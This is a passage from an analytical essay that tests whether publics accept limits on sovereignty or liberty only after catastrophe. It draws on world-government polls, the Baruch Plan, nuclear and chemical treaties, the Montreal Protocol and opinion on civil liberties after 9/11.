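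With each country counted equally, the bare proposal got 48 per cent support. Support was 67 per cent when the government was democratic, 66 per cent when it was limited to global issues and 69 per cent when it was both. The researchers had predicted this. They suspected that the phrase on its own makes people think of a global tyranny, the "soulless despotism" that Immanuel Kant feared in 1795, and that elections or a limited remit would calm that fear. Their results fit this explanation. Support was only 2 or 3 points higher with both reassurances than with one. It seems that either is enough to calm the fear of tyranny, and that those still opposed object to something else.

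The pandemic versions roughly indicate whether a current disaster makes the idea more attractive. A world government for global issues "like the current coronavirus pandemic" got 64 per cent support, slightly less than one for climate change, poverty and peace. A democratic version got 72 per cent, the highest score. Only respondents in the ten countries polled in 2021 saw these versions, so the averages are not strictly comparable. Still, support seems to have been about the same whether the question mentioned a pandemic that had already killed millions of people or problems that respondents had lived with for decades.

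Majorities in 11 of the 17 countries rejected the bare proposal. Only Americans rejected the version that was both democratic and limited, by 55 per cent to 45. Support for that version was next lowest in Russia, at 56 per cent, and Argentina, at 58 per cent. It ranged from 75 to 82 per cent in Egypt, India, Kenya, Indonesia, South Korea, Colombia and Hungary. Majorities in Britain and Russia opposed at least one of the more detailed proposals. Americans opposed every version, with 70 per cent against the bare one.

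Ghassim and Pauli also found that support tended to be higher in countries that are populous, poor, unfree or weak. They had data from only 17 countries, and these traits often go together, so they could not cleanly separate the effects. People may reasonably be basing their answers on what they expect their country to gain. An Indian voter might expect India to have more influence in a world parliament than it has now, and an American would expect the United States to have less.

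This makes the worldwide averages a poor guide to whether reform is possible. Weighting countries by population raises support for the bare proposal from 48 to 58 per cent, largely because China and India then make up two-thirds of the total. But a worldwide majority can't bring a treaty into force. A body meant to control nuclear weapons or dangerous technology would most need the powerful states, whose publics like the proposal least.

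In *Public majorities worldwide support a democratic world government focused on global issues*, a summary for the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, the researchers write that their study "refutes" the argument that most people would not support such proposals. It does refute the unexamined assumption that the public hates the idea, but the claim that publics accept limits on freedom only after catastrophe depends on what voters would do when faced with a real proposal.

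### Tests of sincerity

Adrien Fabre, Thomas Douenne and Linus Mattauch (2025), in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, tried to find out whether people mean such answers. They asked 8,000 people in France, Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States about a scheme that would cap the world's carbon emissions, sell permits to emit and share the money equally among the world's adults. Most people in rich countries would lose money under the scheme, and the researchers told respondents roughly how much, which was about $85 a month for a typical American. About three-quarters of the Europeans and just over half of the Americans supported it.

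People might say this only to appear generous, so the researchers used a method that hides individual answers. They showed respondents a list of policies and asked how many they supported, but not which ones. Some lists, chosen at random, included the global scheme. The difference in average count between lists with and without the scheme estimates the share of people who support it. This estimate was close to the openly stated figure, so a wish to look good does not seem to explain the support.

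Fabre and colleagues also invited people to sign a petition whose results would go to their head of state or government. Majorities of Europeans signed, though somewhat fewer than had expressed support. In a choice between American candidates, adding the scheme to a Democrat's platform did not significantly reduce the candidate's support.

This is better evidence than the foundation's polls, because respondents knew what they would pay. It concerns money more than authority, though a binding world cap would also take a large decision away from national parliaments. But signing a petition in an online survey requires no sacrifice, and none of the respondents had been through a months-long campaign in which an opposition party and half the newspapers argued that the scheme would ruin them.

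### How far a yes can be trusted

Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, 1981) describes an American experiment in which about 60 per cent of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, while about 57 per cent of another group agreed that social conditions are more to blame. These figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so some respondents must have been ready to accept either statement.

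The 2017 poll shows signs of this agreement bias. People who thought the present international system could already make the decisions needed on global risks had less reason to want a new organisation, but 79 per cent of them wanted one, compared with 67 per cent of those who thought the system could not. Differences between countries again explain only about a third of the gap. The sovereignty question was less exposed to the bias because it made people choose between opposite statements, which may be one reason it produced a lower figure. Ghassim and Pauli's central finding, the 21-point rise in support, is even less exposed. A habit of saying yes would raise support in all their groups by about the same amount, so it could inflate the 69 per cent without creating much of the rise.

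Most of the questions also name a benefit without saying what people would have to give up for it. In 2017, according to China Daily, 88 per cent of respondents were prepared to change their living standards to prevent future climate catastrophes. The question didn't define the "considerable changes" involved, so respondents could decide for themselves what those were. Crooked Timber doubts that voters would accept a Latin American standard of living, and the survey doesn't contradict this, because most of the 88 per cent were probably not imagining such a change.

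Public support for giving up sovereignty can fall once a campaign makes people consider the drawbacks. Early in 2005, polls in France put support for the proposed European constitution at around 60 per cent. The referendum campaign then linked the treaty to worries about jobs, competition from eastern Europe and an unpopular government, and in May about 55 per cent voted against it. But voters in nine countries had approved membership of the European Union in referendums in 2003 without a catastrophe to frighten them into it, even though joining meant giving up far more sovereignty than most global proposals would. They expected markets, subsidies and security in return, and a body to prevent human extinction would find it hard to match those benefits.

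Polls that only count supporters and opponents also don't measure how much the issue matters to each voter. Someone can sincerely favour a global authority without it affecting her vote, because she cares more about wages, hospitals or immigration. Parties have little to gain from courting her on the subject, but they can be badly hurt by a smaller number of opponents who would switch parties over it.

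### Britain in 2016 and 2017

In the United Kingdom, survey answers can be compared unusually directly with a referendum result. On 23 June 2016, 52 per cent of voters chose to leave the European Union, the most developed supranational body in the world. Ten months later, in the ComRes poll, 54 per cent of British respondents said they were willing to give up some sovereignty to help with global risks, and 69 per cent wanted a new supranational organisation, even though the preamble had named the EU as an example of one.

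The two results conflict less than they seem to, partly because ComRes interviewed nobody over 64, and around three in five voters above that age had backed leaving. Across the eight countries, willingness to give up sovereignty fell from 68 per cent among people aged 18 to 24 to 48 per cent among those aged 55 to 64. People over 64 were then roughly 23 per cent of British adults. If 45 per cent of them had been willing, the British figure would have been about 52 per cent. It would have dropped below half only if fewer than about 37 per cent of them were willing.

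Not everyone who voted to leave did so for the sake of sovereignty, either. In a large poll on the day of the referendum, the Conservative peer and pollster Michael Ashcroft found that 49 per cent of Leave voters, or about a quarter of everyone who voted, said their main reason was the principle that decisions about the UK should be taken in the UK. In the 2017 poll, 28 per cent refused to give up any sovereignty. The two shares are close partly by luck, since the samples differ and many other Leave voters also cared about sovereignty, but the similarity suggests that the 2017 poll did find the people who objected in principle.

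The poll could not measure how undecided and mildly favourable respondents would react once the vague idea became a particular institution. Giving up "some sovereignty" in exchange for help with nuclear war sounds like a good bargain when no institution is specified. The EU had a budget, a court and rules on free movement, which a campaign could attack. In most months between 2006 and 2014, fewer than one in ten Britons polled by Ipsos MORI named Europe as an important issue facing the country, so pollsters could have described British membership as a settled matter. It became the dominant question in politics after parties and newspapers had fought over it.

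Ghassim and Pauli polled Britain in March 2018, when the terms of its departure from the EU were in the news daily. Of those who gave an opinion, 64 per cent supported a democratic world government limited to global issues. Another 22 per cent of the sample gave no opinion, so about half of everyone asked was in favour. The 2017 poll, corrected for age, suggests roughly the same level of support, although a different firm ran it and asked different questions. A campaign for a global body in Britain would probably start with about half the public behind it, but its supporters would have thought about the idea less than its opponents had.

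### Voters or politicians

Advocates of global reform read the same surveys as proof that politicians are the obstacle. They argue that ministers guard their own powers and assume, without testing it, that voters would punish them for giving any up. There is some evidence that politicians misjudge the public. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron's *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018) found that American politicians in both parties considerably overestimated how conservative their constituents were on several issues. If leaders make the same mistake about world institutions, they could be refusing reforms that their voters would accept.

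Other research suggests the opposite. Lisa Dellmuth and colleagues (2022), in *The Elite-Citizen Gap in International Organization Legitimacy*, surveyed leaders and ordinary citizens in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States, and found that leaders generally had more confidence in international organisations. Those who negotiate treaties may be more willing than their voters to accept international authority, and nervous about that difference. But confidence in the UN as it exists does not imply readiness to obey a stronger body, since a minister might admire an organisation precisely because it cannot overrule her.

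The two readings make different predictions. If politicians are the obstacle, a candidate who endorses a specific body with binding powers should lose few votes, support should survive a well-funded opposing campaign, and leaders who learn what their constituents think should become bolder. If voters are the obstacle, support should fall as people hear about the costs and about foreigners outvoting them, and politicians who propose such a body should lose votes. Researchers could test part of this cheaply by giving randomly chosen legislators accurate polling from their own districts and watching what they propose. The candidate experiment by Fabre and colleagues slightly favours the view that politicians are too timid, but the French referendum favours the view that their caution is justified.

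The answer may also differ by country. Majorities in Canada and South Korea approve of a democratic world government limited to global issues, but no large party in either country proposes one to voters. In the United States, most people who gave an opinion rejected each version that Ghassim and Pauli offered, and nearly a third of the sample gave no opinion. American voters favoured the foundation's "supranational organisation" in 2017, though most of those in favour said "maybe". An American president who wanted such a body would be wise not to call it a government, and would still need 67 senators to approve the treaty.

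## Historical cases: nuclear weapons, and treaties agreed without a disaster

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand them over to an international body, along with much of the industry that made them. The proposal failed. It is about as direct a test of the claim as history provides, because a disaster had just happened, nearly everyone knew about it, and a powerful government had proposed in detail to give up sovereignty.

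Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) warn in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that this failure is only a single observation, because one large shock could have produced a different outcome. They advise paying less attention to the outcome than to the many decisions along the way, which show how people took in new information and acted on it.

A list of the great international reforms of the twentieth century can also make the claim look stronger than it is. The League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war, but that century had so many wars that almost any reform came after one. Such a list omits disasters that changed little. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, yet governments did not respond by creating an authority with binding powers over epidemics. Above all, the list omits reforms that came without a disaster. A single clear case of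 a public accepting a serious limit in calm times would refute the claim that publics do so only after catastrophe.

### From Hiroshima to Korea

Fifty countries signed the UN Charter on 26 June 1945, six weeks before the United States bombed Hiroshima. Many Americans already wanted something stronger, an international police force. *An international police force and public opinion* (Buchanan, 1954) collected American polls on the idea going back to 1939. Time's *Freedom from Attack*, published during the war, reported that 74 per cent of people in a recent Gallup poll favoured such a force.

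The atomic bomb made the idea of world government more urgent. In 1946 surveys described by Eberhart (2020, first published in the 1940s), 98 per cent of Americans had heard of the bomb, including people who had never heard of the United Nations. History News Network's *Who's Afraid of World Government?* recounts that in October 1945 twenty prominent Americans, including Albert Einstein and a Supreme Court justice, called for a "Federal Constitution of the World". Scientists who had built the bomb went to Washington to warn that other countries would soon have it too.

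In January 1946 the UN set up an Atomic Energy Commission. To prepare the American position, the diplomat Dean Acheson and the public administrator David Lilienthal consulted a group led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The resulting Acheson-Lilienthal report, completed in March, assumed that inspectors alone could not stop a country from secretly making bombs. It therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN that would own the world's uranium mines and refineries and carry out all the dangerous work. Countries could run power stations on fuel that the authority had "denatured", which experts wrongly believed would make it useless for weapons. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no country would have a decisive lead if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages, at the end of the process.

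President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to present the plan and gave him power to change it. Baruch left most mining and refining to private companies. He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and wanted to abolish the UN Security Council veto on atomic matters. His plan began with a survey of Soviet resources and let the United States go on making bombs in the meantime. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium and the secrecy of its research, and that the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to play.

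The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order in June. All countries would destroy their bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, each would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Neither government could accept the other's first step. In December the commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

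Much of the popular movement's growth came after this. Several groups merged in February 1947 to form the United World Federalists, which began with about 18,000 members. Yoder, in *The United World Federalists*, puts membership at 45,000 in 720 local chapters by 1949. By then twenty state legislatures had endorsed world government. Ninety-one members of the House of Representatives introduced a resolution to make world federation a "fundamental objective" of American foreign policy.

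Connecticut voters supported the federalists by 130,548 to 11,467, or 92 per cent, in a referendum held with the 1948 presidential election. But about 880,000 people in the state voted for president, and roughly five in six of them either skipped the referendum question or never saw it.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, years earlier than most American officials expected, and North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. Neither shock revived interest in a world authority. The United States responded to the Soviet test by developing the hydrogen bomb. Patriotic societies told a Senate committee that world federalists were subversive, and state legislatures began withdrawing their endorsements. In 1952 Senator Pat McCarran secured a ban on federal money for agencies that promoted world government. By 1956 the first president of the United World Federalists, Cord Meyer,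 had joined the CIA, and the group's membership had fallen to 17,000 from about 40,000 in 1951.

Yoder blames the federalists themselves for much of this. They had argued that nationalism was the danger, but when nationalists attacked them, they tried to prove they were patriotic and anti-communist. In 1951 they even endorsed a partial federation in case the Soviet Union stayed out. Yoder is probably right that this timidity made the movement lose its purpose, though, as he partly concedes, a bolder movement would still have faced Stalin's opposition.

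### What Americans told pollsters

Most Americans in 1945 doubted that they could keep the bomb to themselves. Gallup's *Timeline of Polling History* reports that 65 per cent that year thought the secret would get out, and Zaidi and Dafoe cite surveys from September that put the share at 90 per cent. Yet about 70 per cent in those September surveys did not want to share the secret with other countries.

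The questions about a world authority varied so much that the answers don't form a trend:

| When | Proposal | In favour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the war | An international police force | 74% | Time |
| October 1945 | International control of atomic energy through the Security Council | 17% | Zaidi and Dafoe |
| October 1945 | An agreement between countries never to use atomic bombs in war | 67% | Zaidi and Dafoe |
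| 1946 | A UN with power to control all armed forces, including America's | 54% | Gallup |
| 1946 | An international police force in place of national armed forces | 52% | Yoder |
| 1948 | American action to turn the UN into a strong federation | 63% | Yoder |

The two rows for 1946 may describe the same poll. Yoder gives 52 per cent in favour, 24 per cent against and 22 per cent undecided, which adds up to only 98. With Gallup's 54 per cent in favour, the total would be 100. Gallup asked about a stronger UN again in 1947 and found about 56 per cent in favour. The 1948 figure comes from a Roper poll that Cord Meyer cited in a letter to the *New York Times*, and he had good reason to choose a favourable poll.

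A majority therefore favoured a world authority with command over armies, but people were much less willing to give up the one advantage their country had. Modern polls show a milder version of this inconsistency, in which some people want a world body with the power to enforce its decisions but refuse to give up any sovereignty to it. The wartime figure also makes it doubtful that Hiroshima created the support. The war itself may have created it, and that would still fit the claim, because the war killed about 3 per cent of the world's population.

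Fear alone did not sustain the support. People were very frightened, but more and more of them were frightened of the Soviet Union. According to a 1947 magazine article on Old Magazine Articles, Gallup found within a year of Japan's surrender that almost nobody expected Russia to cooperate and that 65 per cent expected another war within 25 years. The pollster Elmo Roper concluded in 1946 that most Americans still believed in a strong world organisation, but he predicted that distrust of Russian ambitions could change their minds.

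### Rivalry or refusal

The Baruch Plan failed in December 1946, when polls showed majority support for an even more sweeping transfer of power, so it is hard to blame public refusal for the failure. The public turned against world government later, if at all. The collapse of the world government movement after 1950 is evidence about activists and legislators, who may have run ahead of public opinion.

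Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb and would probably not have accepted any form of control. American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years and valued the leverage it gave them. Even goodwill might not have solved the problem of inspections. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to bomb, and the Soviet government feared foreigners on its territory in any case.

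Public opinion sometimes helped. Domestic pressure led Truman to commit to international control in late 1945, before his secretary of state could demand anything in return. There was also little public support for the preventive war that several generals wanted. But voters limited what Truman could offer. News of Soviet spies in February 1946 made people more anxious about the "atomic secret", and he had chosen Baruch partly to satisfy Congress. American opinion therefore pushed the plan towards terms the Soviet Union was sure to reject, although the Soviets would probably have rejected gentler ones too.

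The evidence favours rivalry between states as the main cause of the plan's failure, but nobody knows whether the public would have accepted it, because the Senate never voted on a treaty and voters never saw foreign officials take over an American factory. The case does show that a frightened public and a ready proposal are not enough to produce an agreement. After 1950, when the danger was plainer than ever, support for a preventive war began to grow.

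### The missile crisis and the test ban

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the best example of a near-miss that the public knew about. American spy planes had found Soviet missiles in Cuba, and on 22 October President Kennedy went on television to announce the discovery and a naval blockade. For the next six days, until the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, people in many countries feared nuclear war. Within a year the two governments had agreed on a direct communications link, the "hotline", and on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

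The crisis clearly helped bring about the hotline. Officials in Washington had needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's long messages, and by then he had sent another with tougher terms. People had suggested a direct link before, but now both leaders knew how dangerous it could be not to have one. The link was also cheap and took no power away from either of them.

The test ban had a much longer history. Fallout from Castle Bravo started the demand for a ban in 1954, and formal talks began in Geneva in 1958. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union observed a voluntary pause in testing until the Soviet Union broke it in 1961. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, the Americans and British proposed two draft treaties. One would have banned all tests, and the other exempted underground tests and closely resembled the treaty the three governments signed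 a year later. The Soviet Union rejected both.

In 1957, five years before the Cuban missile crisis, a Gallup poll found that about 63 per cent of Americans would stop testing hydrogen bombs if every other country, including Russia, did the same. The crisis may have added to that support, but the sharpest recorded rise came later, between July and September 1963, when unqualified approval of the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Louis Harris's polls rose from roughly half of Americans to about 80 per cent. Nothing frightening happened that summer, but Kennedy explained the treaty on television, and a citizens' committee campaigned for it after letters to Congress ran heavily against ratification. Norman Cousins, who had led the United World Federalists in the 1950s, helped to organise that campaign. The Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19.

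So the crisis seems to have changed two leaders' minds more than the public's. Khrushchev in particular had rejected nearly the same bargain beforehand, though his growing quarrel with China may also have helped change his mind.

The crisis did not make either side give up much sovereignty. A ban on all tests would have needed foreign inspectors, because the instruments of the time could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans had come down to seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and Khrushchev offered three at most. Even after nearly going to war, the two sides could not agree on a number, so the treaty did not cover underground tests. Both countries carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing it. The treaty reduced the radioactive fallout in ordinary people's milk and required nothing of them.

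### A secret alarm and a public campaign

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. The system had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches.

This was perhaps as close to catastrophe as anything in the missile crisis, but the public did not learn about it until the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, so it had no effect on opinion when it might have mattered. Governments have reasons to hide their closest calls, since these embarrass the military and reveal how its warning systems work. Anyone who counts on near-misses to bring reform is assuming that people will hear about them in time, and with military technology they often don't.

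Americans were meanwhile campaigning against nuclear weapons without knowing about Petrov. In 1980 the arms researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying them. Perhaps a million people demonstrated in New York in favour of this "freeze" in June 1982, and that November voters approved it in eight of the nine states where it was on the ballot. The House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate did not. No nuclear weapon had been used in war since 1945. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had made people more nervous about reactors, but the campaign won support mainly because arms talks had collapsed and officials had spoken casually about fighting and winning a nuclear war.

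The freeze is good evidence that a public can become alarmed, and vote accordingly, without a new disaster, but weaker evidence that it will accept sacrifices. Supporters wanted both countries to freeze their arsenals, and support fell sharply when pollsters suggested that the Soviet Union might cheat undetected. President Reagan opposed the freeze and won 49 states in 1984, so few voters can have cared enough about the freeze to vote against him.

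The campaign's part in what followed is hard to measure. In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy all their intermediate-range land-based missiles and to let each other's inspectors watch. The two countries had been unable to agree on such intrusive inspections in 1946 or 1963. Gorbachev's wish to spend less on weapons was probably the most important cause. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 also affected him deeply, so a defender of the claim could point to it. But it was a reactor accident in one country, and it did not frighten Americans into accepting Soviet inspectors.

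### War settlements and great powers

The League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war within months, so they look like the best support for the claim. In *After Victory* (2001), the American political scientist G. John Ikenberry argues instead that major wars lead to new institutions because they destroy the old order and leave one state much stronger than the rest. That state can dominate the others, abandon them, or use its temporary advantage to set rules that will still serve it when it is weaker. Weaker states accept the rules if they also restrain the winner. Ikenberry thinks democracies are better at making this bargain because their open politics makes their promises easier to believe.

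In Ikenberry's account, war leads to new settlements mainly because it redistributes power and clears away old institutions, and fear has little to do with it. A catastrophe that hurt every country and left no leading state might therefore create plenty of fear but no settlement. Ikenberry also includes the end of the Cold War, when power shifted enormously without a major war and Western states extended or created several institutions. His subject is relations between states, however, and voters or, more often, their representatives can still defeat a bargain that states have reached.

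The American response to the two organisations gives the claim some support. The Senate rejected membership of the League in 1919 and 1920 but approved the UN Charter in July 1945 by 89 votes to 2. By then there had been a second, deadlier war, and Americans widely believed that staying out of the League had been a mistake. But the Charter gave the United States a veto, so joining the UN required less of the country than joining the League would have.

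The ideas were much older than the disasters. Nearly 50 new peace organisations appeared in the United States between 1900 and 1914, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *America's Peace Movement, 1900-1986*. Theodore Roosevelt recommended the American Constitution as a model for world federation in 1910. The wars seem to have opened policy windows for proposals that already had supporters, as Kingdon's theory would predict.

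Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, asked why states so rarely take extraordinary action to protect humanity. His dissertation abstract, reprinted on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, starts from the theory of securitisation, in which leaders persuade an audience that something threatens its survival so that it accepts measures it would normally reject. "Macrosecuritisation" applies this to threats to all of humanity. Sears examined the attempt to control atomic energy, the Biological Weapons Convention and AI since 2014, and concluded that the outcome depends mainly on whether the great powers agree or compete.

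He names three influences on that outcome: the stability of the distribution of power, the strength of the domestic groups promoting each view of the threat, and what leaders believe. When these favour a national view of security, fear of a rival outweighs fear of the shared danger. This fits the American reaction to the Soviet test of 1949 very well. It also implies that a larger scare would not help if each side blamed the other for it.

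The theory risks being somewhat circular, because agreement among the great powers is a large part of what success means. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find earlier explanations of these failures unconvincing and improvised. They look instead at how warnings about nuclear weapons and climate change treat humanity's remaining time as possibly limited. Voters play little part in either account. If Sears is right, writers who claim that democratic publics accept limits on freedom only after catastrophe may be wrong to focus on the public rather than governments, at least where the danger is a weapon that several governments want.

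### Three treaties without a disaster

Governments have agreed to some limits before any catastrophe forced them to. Three treaties are useful tests because they covered a weapon of mass destruction, a global environmental danger and a weapon that armies had barely used.

| Treaty | Cost to ordinary people | Who had to change | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Almost none | Military laboratories | Nuclear and conventional weapons |
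| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Small, mostly through dearer cooling equipment | A few dozen chemical firms and the industries they supplied | Available for most spray cans; several years away for refrigeration |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, 1995 | None | Armies and a few arms makers | Other weapons; lasers for aiming and measuring distance stayed legal |

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and his advisers doubted that the military needed them when it had nuclear ones. An accident had helped start the debate in 1968, when thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah, apparently from nerve gas, a chemical weapon. The accident was a warning, but it did not terrify the country into giving up its freedoms. The convention that followed bans states from developing, making or keeping biological weapons.

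States found the Biological Weapons Convention easy to accept partly because it was weak. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, note that it has no system for checking compliance and a support unit of three people. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, by contrast, has an organisation of around 500 staff that carries out inspections. That treaty followed Iraq's use of gas against Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s.

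The comparison suggests that visible victims make governments more willing to accept inspectors. But by 1993 the Cold War had also ended, and the chemical industry had decided to cooperate. The United States rejected a draft inspection agreement for the biological treaty in July 2001, and it kept that position even after someone mailed anthrax to journalists and senators that autumn, killing five people.

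The Montreal Protocol is harder to dismiss as an empty promise. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Two chemists had described the danger in 1974 from theory and laboratory work, and many Americans soon stopped buying CFC sprays, before the government banned most of them in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling drastically each spring. This "ozone hole" alarmed the public, but it had no identifiable victims. Negotiators tried to keep it out of the talks because scientists had not yet established its cause. The hole was a warning shot in the sense used in this debate, though much milder than the ruined cities in Bostrom's examples.

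In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later they agreed to end it altogether. They also gave up a little sovereignty, because a two-thirds majority of members, if they account for enough of the world's consumption, can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, even for countries that voted against the change. Hardly any voters noticed this, which may be one reason the treaty worked.

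The ban on blinding lasers was the least driven by events. The Red Cross and the Swedish government spent years arguing that weapons designed to blind soldiers permanently were too cruel to permit. Governments agreed to ban their use in 1995, when several countries were developing them but no army had blinded large numbers of people with them. The ban is part of a wider convention on conventional weapons that, as Rhodes and Kemp note, has no power to enforce its decisions. The convention has made little progress on autonomous weapons, which the great powers have shown much less interest in restraining.

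Taken literally, the claim that publics and governments accept limits only after catastrophe is false. Its defenders can fairly reply that the treaties didn't require voters to give up anything they would miss, and that a treaty on lasers isn't evidence about whether people would wear Bostrom's neck cameras. But this reply narrows the claim to burdensome limits and concedes that minor ones can be accepted without a disaster. None of the three treaties refutes the narrower claim.

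The nuclear cases complicate this, because the Baruch Plan would also have changed ordinary people's daily lives very little, and it failed even though it followed a disaster. Governments would have lost much more, either their most powerful weapon or the chance to build one. For limits on weapons, the public's sacrifice may therefore matter less than what states think they would lose. Surveillance and large cuts in consumption are different, since they would affect voters directly.

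The cost of a limit can also change once the limit looks likely. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have replacements within about five years if governments created a market for them. Voters or firms who had judged the ozone treaty by the substitutes on sale in 1980 would have greatly overestimated its cost.

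## Terrorist attacks, civil liberties and emergency powers

Terrorism is a better test than arms treaties of what people will put up with in their own lives. On 11 September 2001 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States, and within days the government asked Congress for wider powers to search property, tap telephones and collect business records. Pollsters had asked Americans about giving up liberties to stop terrorism before the attacks and kept asking for years afterwards, so we can see how far opinion moved and how long the change lasted. But the attacks were far smaller than a global catastrophe, and we can only guess how a public would behave after losing several cities.

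### Opinion after 11 September 2001

Davis and Silver (2004), in *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, analysed a national survey they ran from Michigan State University after the September 11 attacks. Interviewers telephoned nearly 1,500 randomly chosen Americans between November 2001 and January 2002. Respondents had to choose between a statement favouring security and one favouring the liberty at stake, rather than say whether they liked a measure.

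Michigan State University's press release *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002) reported that 84 per cent of respondents were worried about another attack, yet nearly 55 per cent were generally unwilling to give the government broader powers if these would limit traditional constitutional protections. Answers varied widely by measure. While 92 per cent opposed investigating non-violent protesters, 77 per cent opposed searching suspects without a warrant and 66 per cent opposed monitoring telephone calls and e-mail, 54 per cent supported a national identity card and 60 per cent thought schoolteachers should have no right to criticise anti-terrorism policy in class. Respondents weren't simply protecting themselves at others' expense, since an identity card would burden everybody, and 82 per cent opposed racial profiling, which would have spared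 most of them.

People who worried about another attack were more willing to trade liberty for security, but among those who distrusted the government, worry made hardly any difference. Davis and Silver's statistical model predicted that people who felt threatened and always trusted the federal government would take the civil-liberties side on 46 to 50 per cent of the questions, compared with 67 to 72 per cent for people who felt no threat and never trusted it. African Americans were more protective of civil liberties than white or Latino respondents, perhaps because they feared what the police would do with new powers as well as terrorism.

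This matters for the second part of the claim, that a disaster changes people's minds. If people dislike their government or blame it for a catastrophe, they might be frightened without consenting to anything. However, a survey taken at one time can't show that fear made people willing to accept limits on freedom. Some respondents may have favoured strong government all along and worried more about terrorists for the same reason.

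Many people also shifted their views when interviewers gave them an argument against the side they had chosen. Of those who wanted to hold suspected foreigners indefinitely, 42 per cent moved towards liberty on hearing that innocent people could be locked up for a long time without charge. Of those who opposed such detention, 43 per cent moved towards security on hearing that it might prevent crimes. Opponents of racial profiling were much firmer, and 70 per cent did not move at all.

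### The rise and the decay

The Pew Research Center and Gallup each repeated a question about terrorism and civil liberties, which makes it possible to track changes in opinion. Pew asked whether the average person will need to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. Gallup asked whether the government should take all necessary steps against terrorism even if they violate civil liberties.

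| When | Question | Share putting security first |
|---|---|---|
| April 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing | Pew's, asked by another pollster | 53% |
| March 1996 and April 1997 | Pew's | 32% |
| Weeks after 11 September 2001 | Pew's | 55% |
| January 2002 | Gallup's | 47% |
| September 2002 | Gallup's | 33% |
| January 2007 | Pew's | 40% |
| 2009 | Pew's | 27% |
| August 2011 | Pew's | 40% |

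(The figures for the 1990s leave out people who gave no opinion, which raises them by a few points.)

The belief that Americans would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism had already risen and fallen once, after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City killed 168 people, before it rose again in 2001. Gallup recorded a 14-point fall in support for anti-terrorism measures that violate civil liberties in the eight months to September 2002, when 62 per cent of Americans thought the government should stop short of such violations. That share was 71 per cent in 2011 and 65 per cent in 2015. Pew's question doesn't measure willingness to give up liberties, since someone can think a sacrifice will be necessary without being willing to make it.

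Fading memory explains only part of the later change in opinion. Pew Research Center's *Eight Years After 9/11, Fewer See Need to Sacrifice Liberties for Safety* (2009) reported an especially sharp fall among Republicans, 51 per cent of whom had thought the sacrifice of liberties necessary in January 2007. Since then, the presidency had passed from George W. Bush to Barack Obama, so a Democrat now held the powers in question. By August 2011 the national figure was back at 40 per cent, according to Pew, though there had been no further attack on the scale of 2001.

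New events could also reverse opinion quickly. *Americans feel the tensions between privacy and security concerns*, a summary from the Benton Institute, describes another Pew question, about whether anti-terrorism policy had gone too far in restricting liberties or not far enough in protecting the country. In 2013, after Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, revealed how much data the agency collected, 47 per cent were more worried that policy had gone too far and 35 per cent that it had not gone far enough. In December 2015, just after attacks in Paris and San Bernardino, California, the figures were 28 and 56 per cent.

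In one survey series, Davis and Silver's team interviewed some of the same people again in early 2003 and in 2004, and the share who put liberty first on the general question hardly changed, going from 55 per cent to 50 and then 54. The first interviews began two months after the attacks, so alarm may already have peaked. People may also give steadier answers when the question spells out what they would lose. Over the three years, changes in people's trust in the government predicted changes in their answers better than changes in their worry about terrorism did.

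### How much attacks change attitudes

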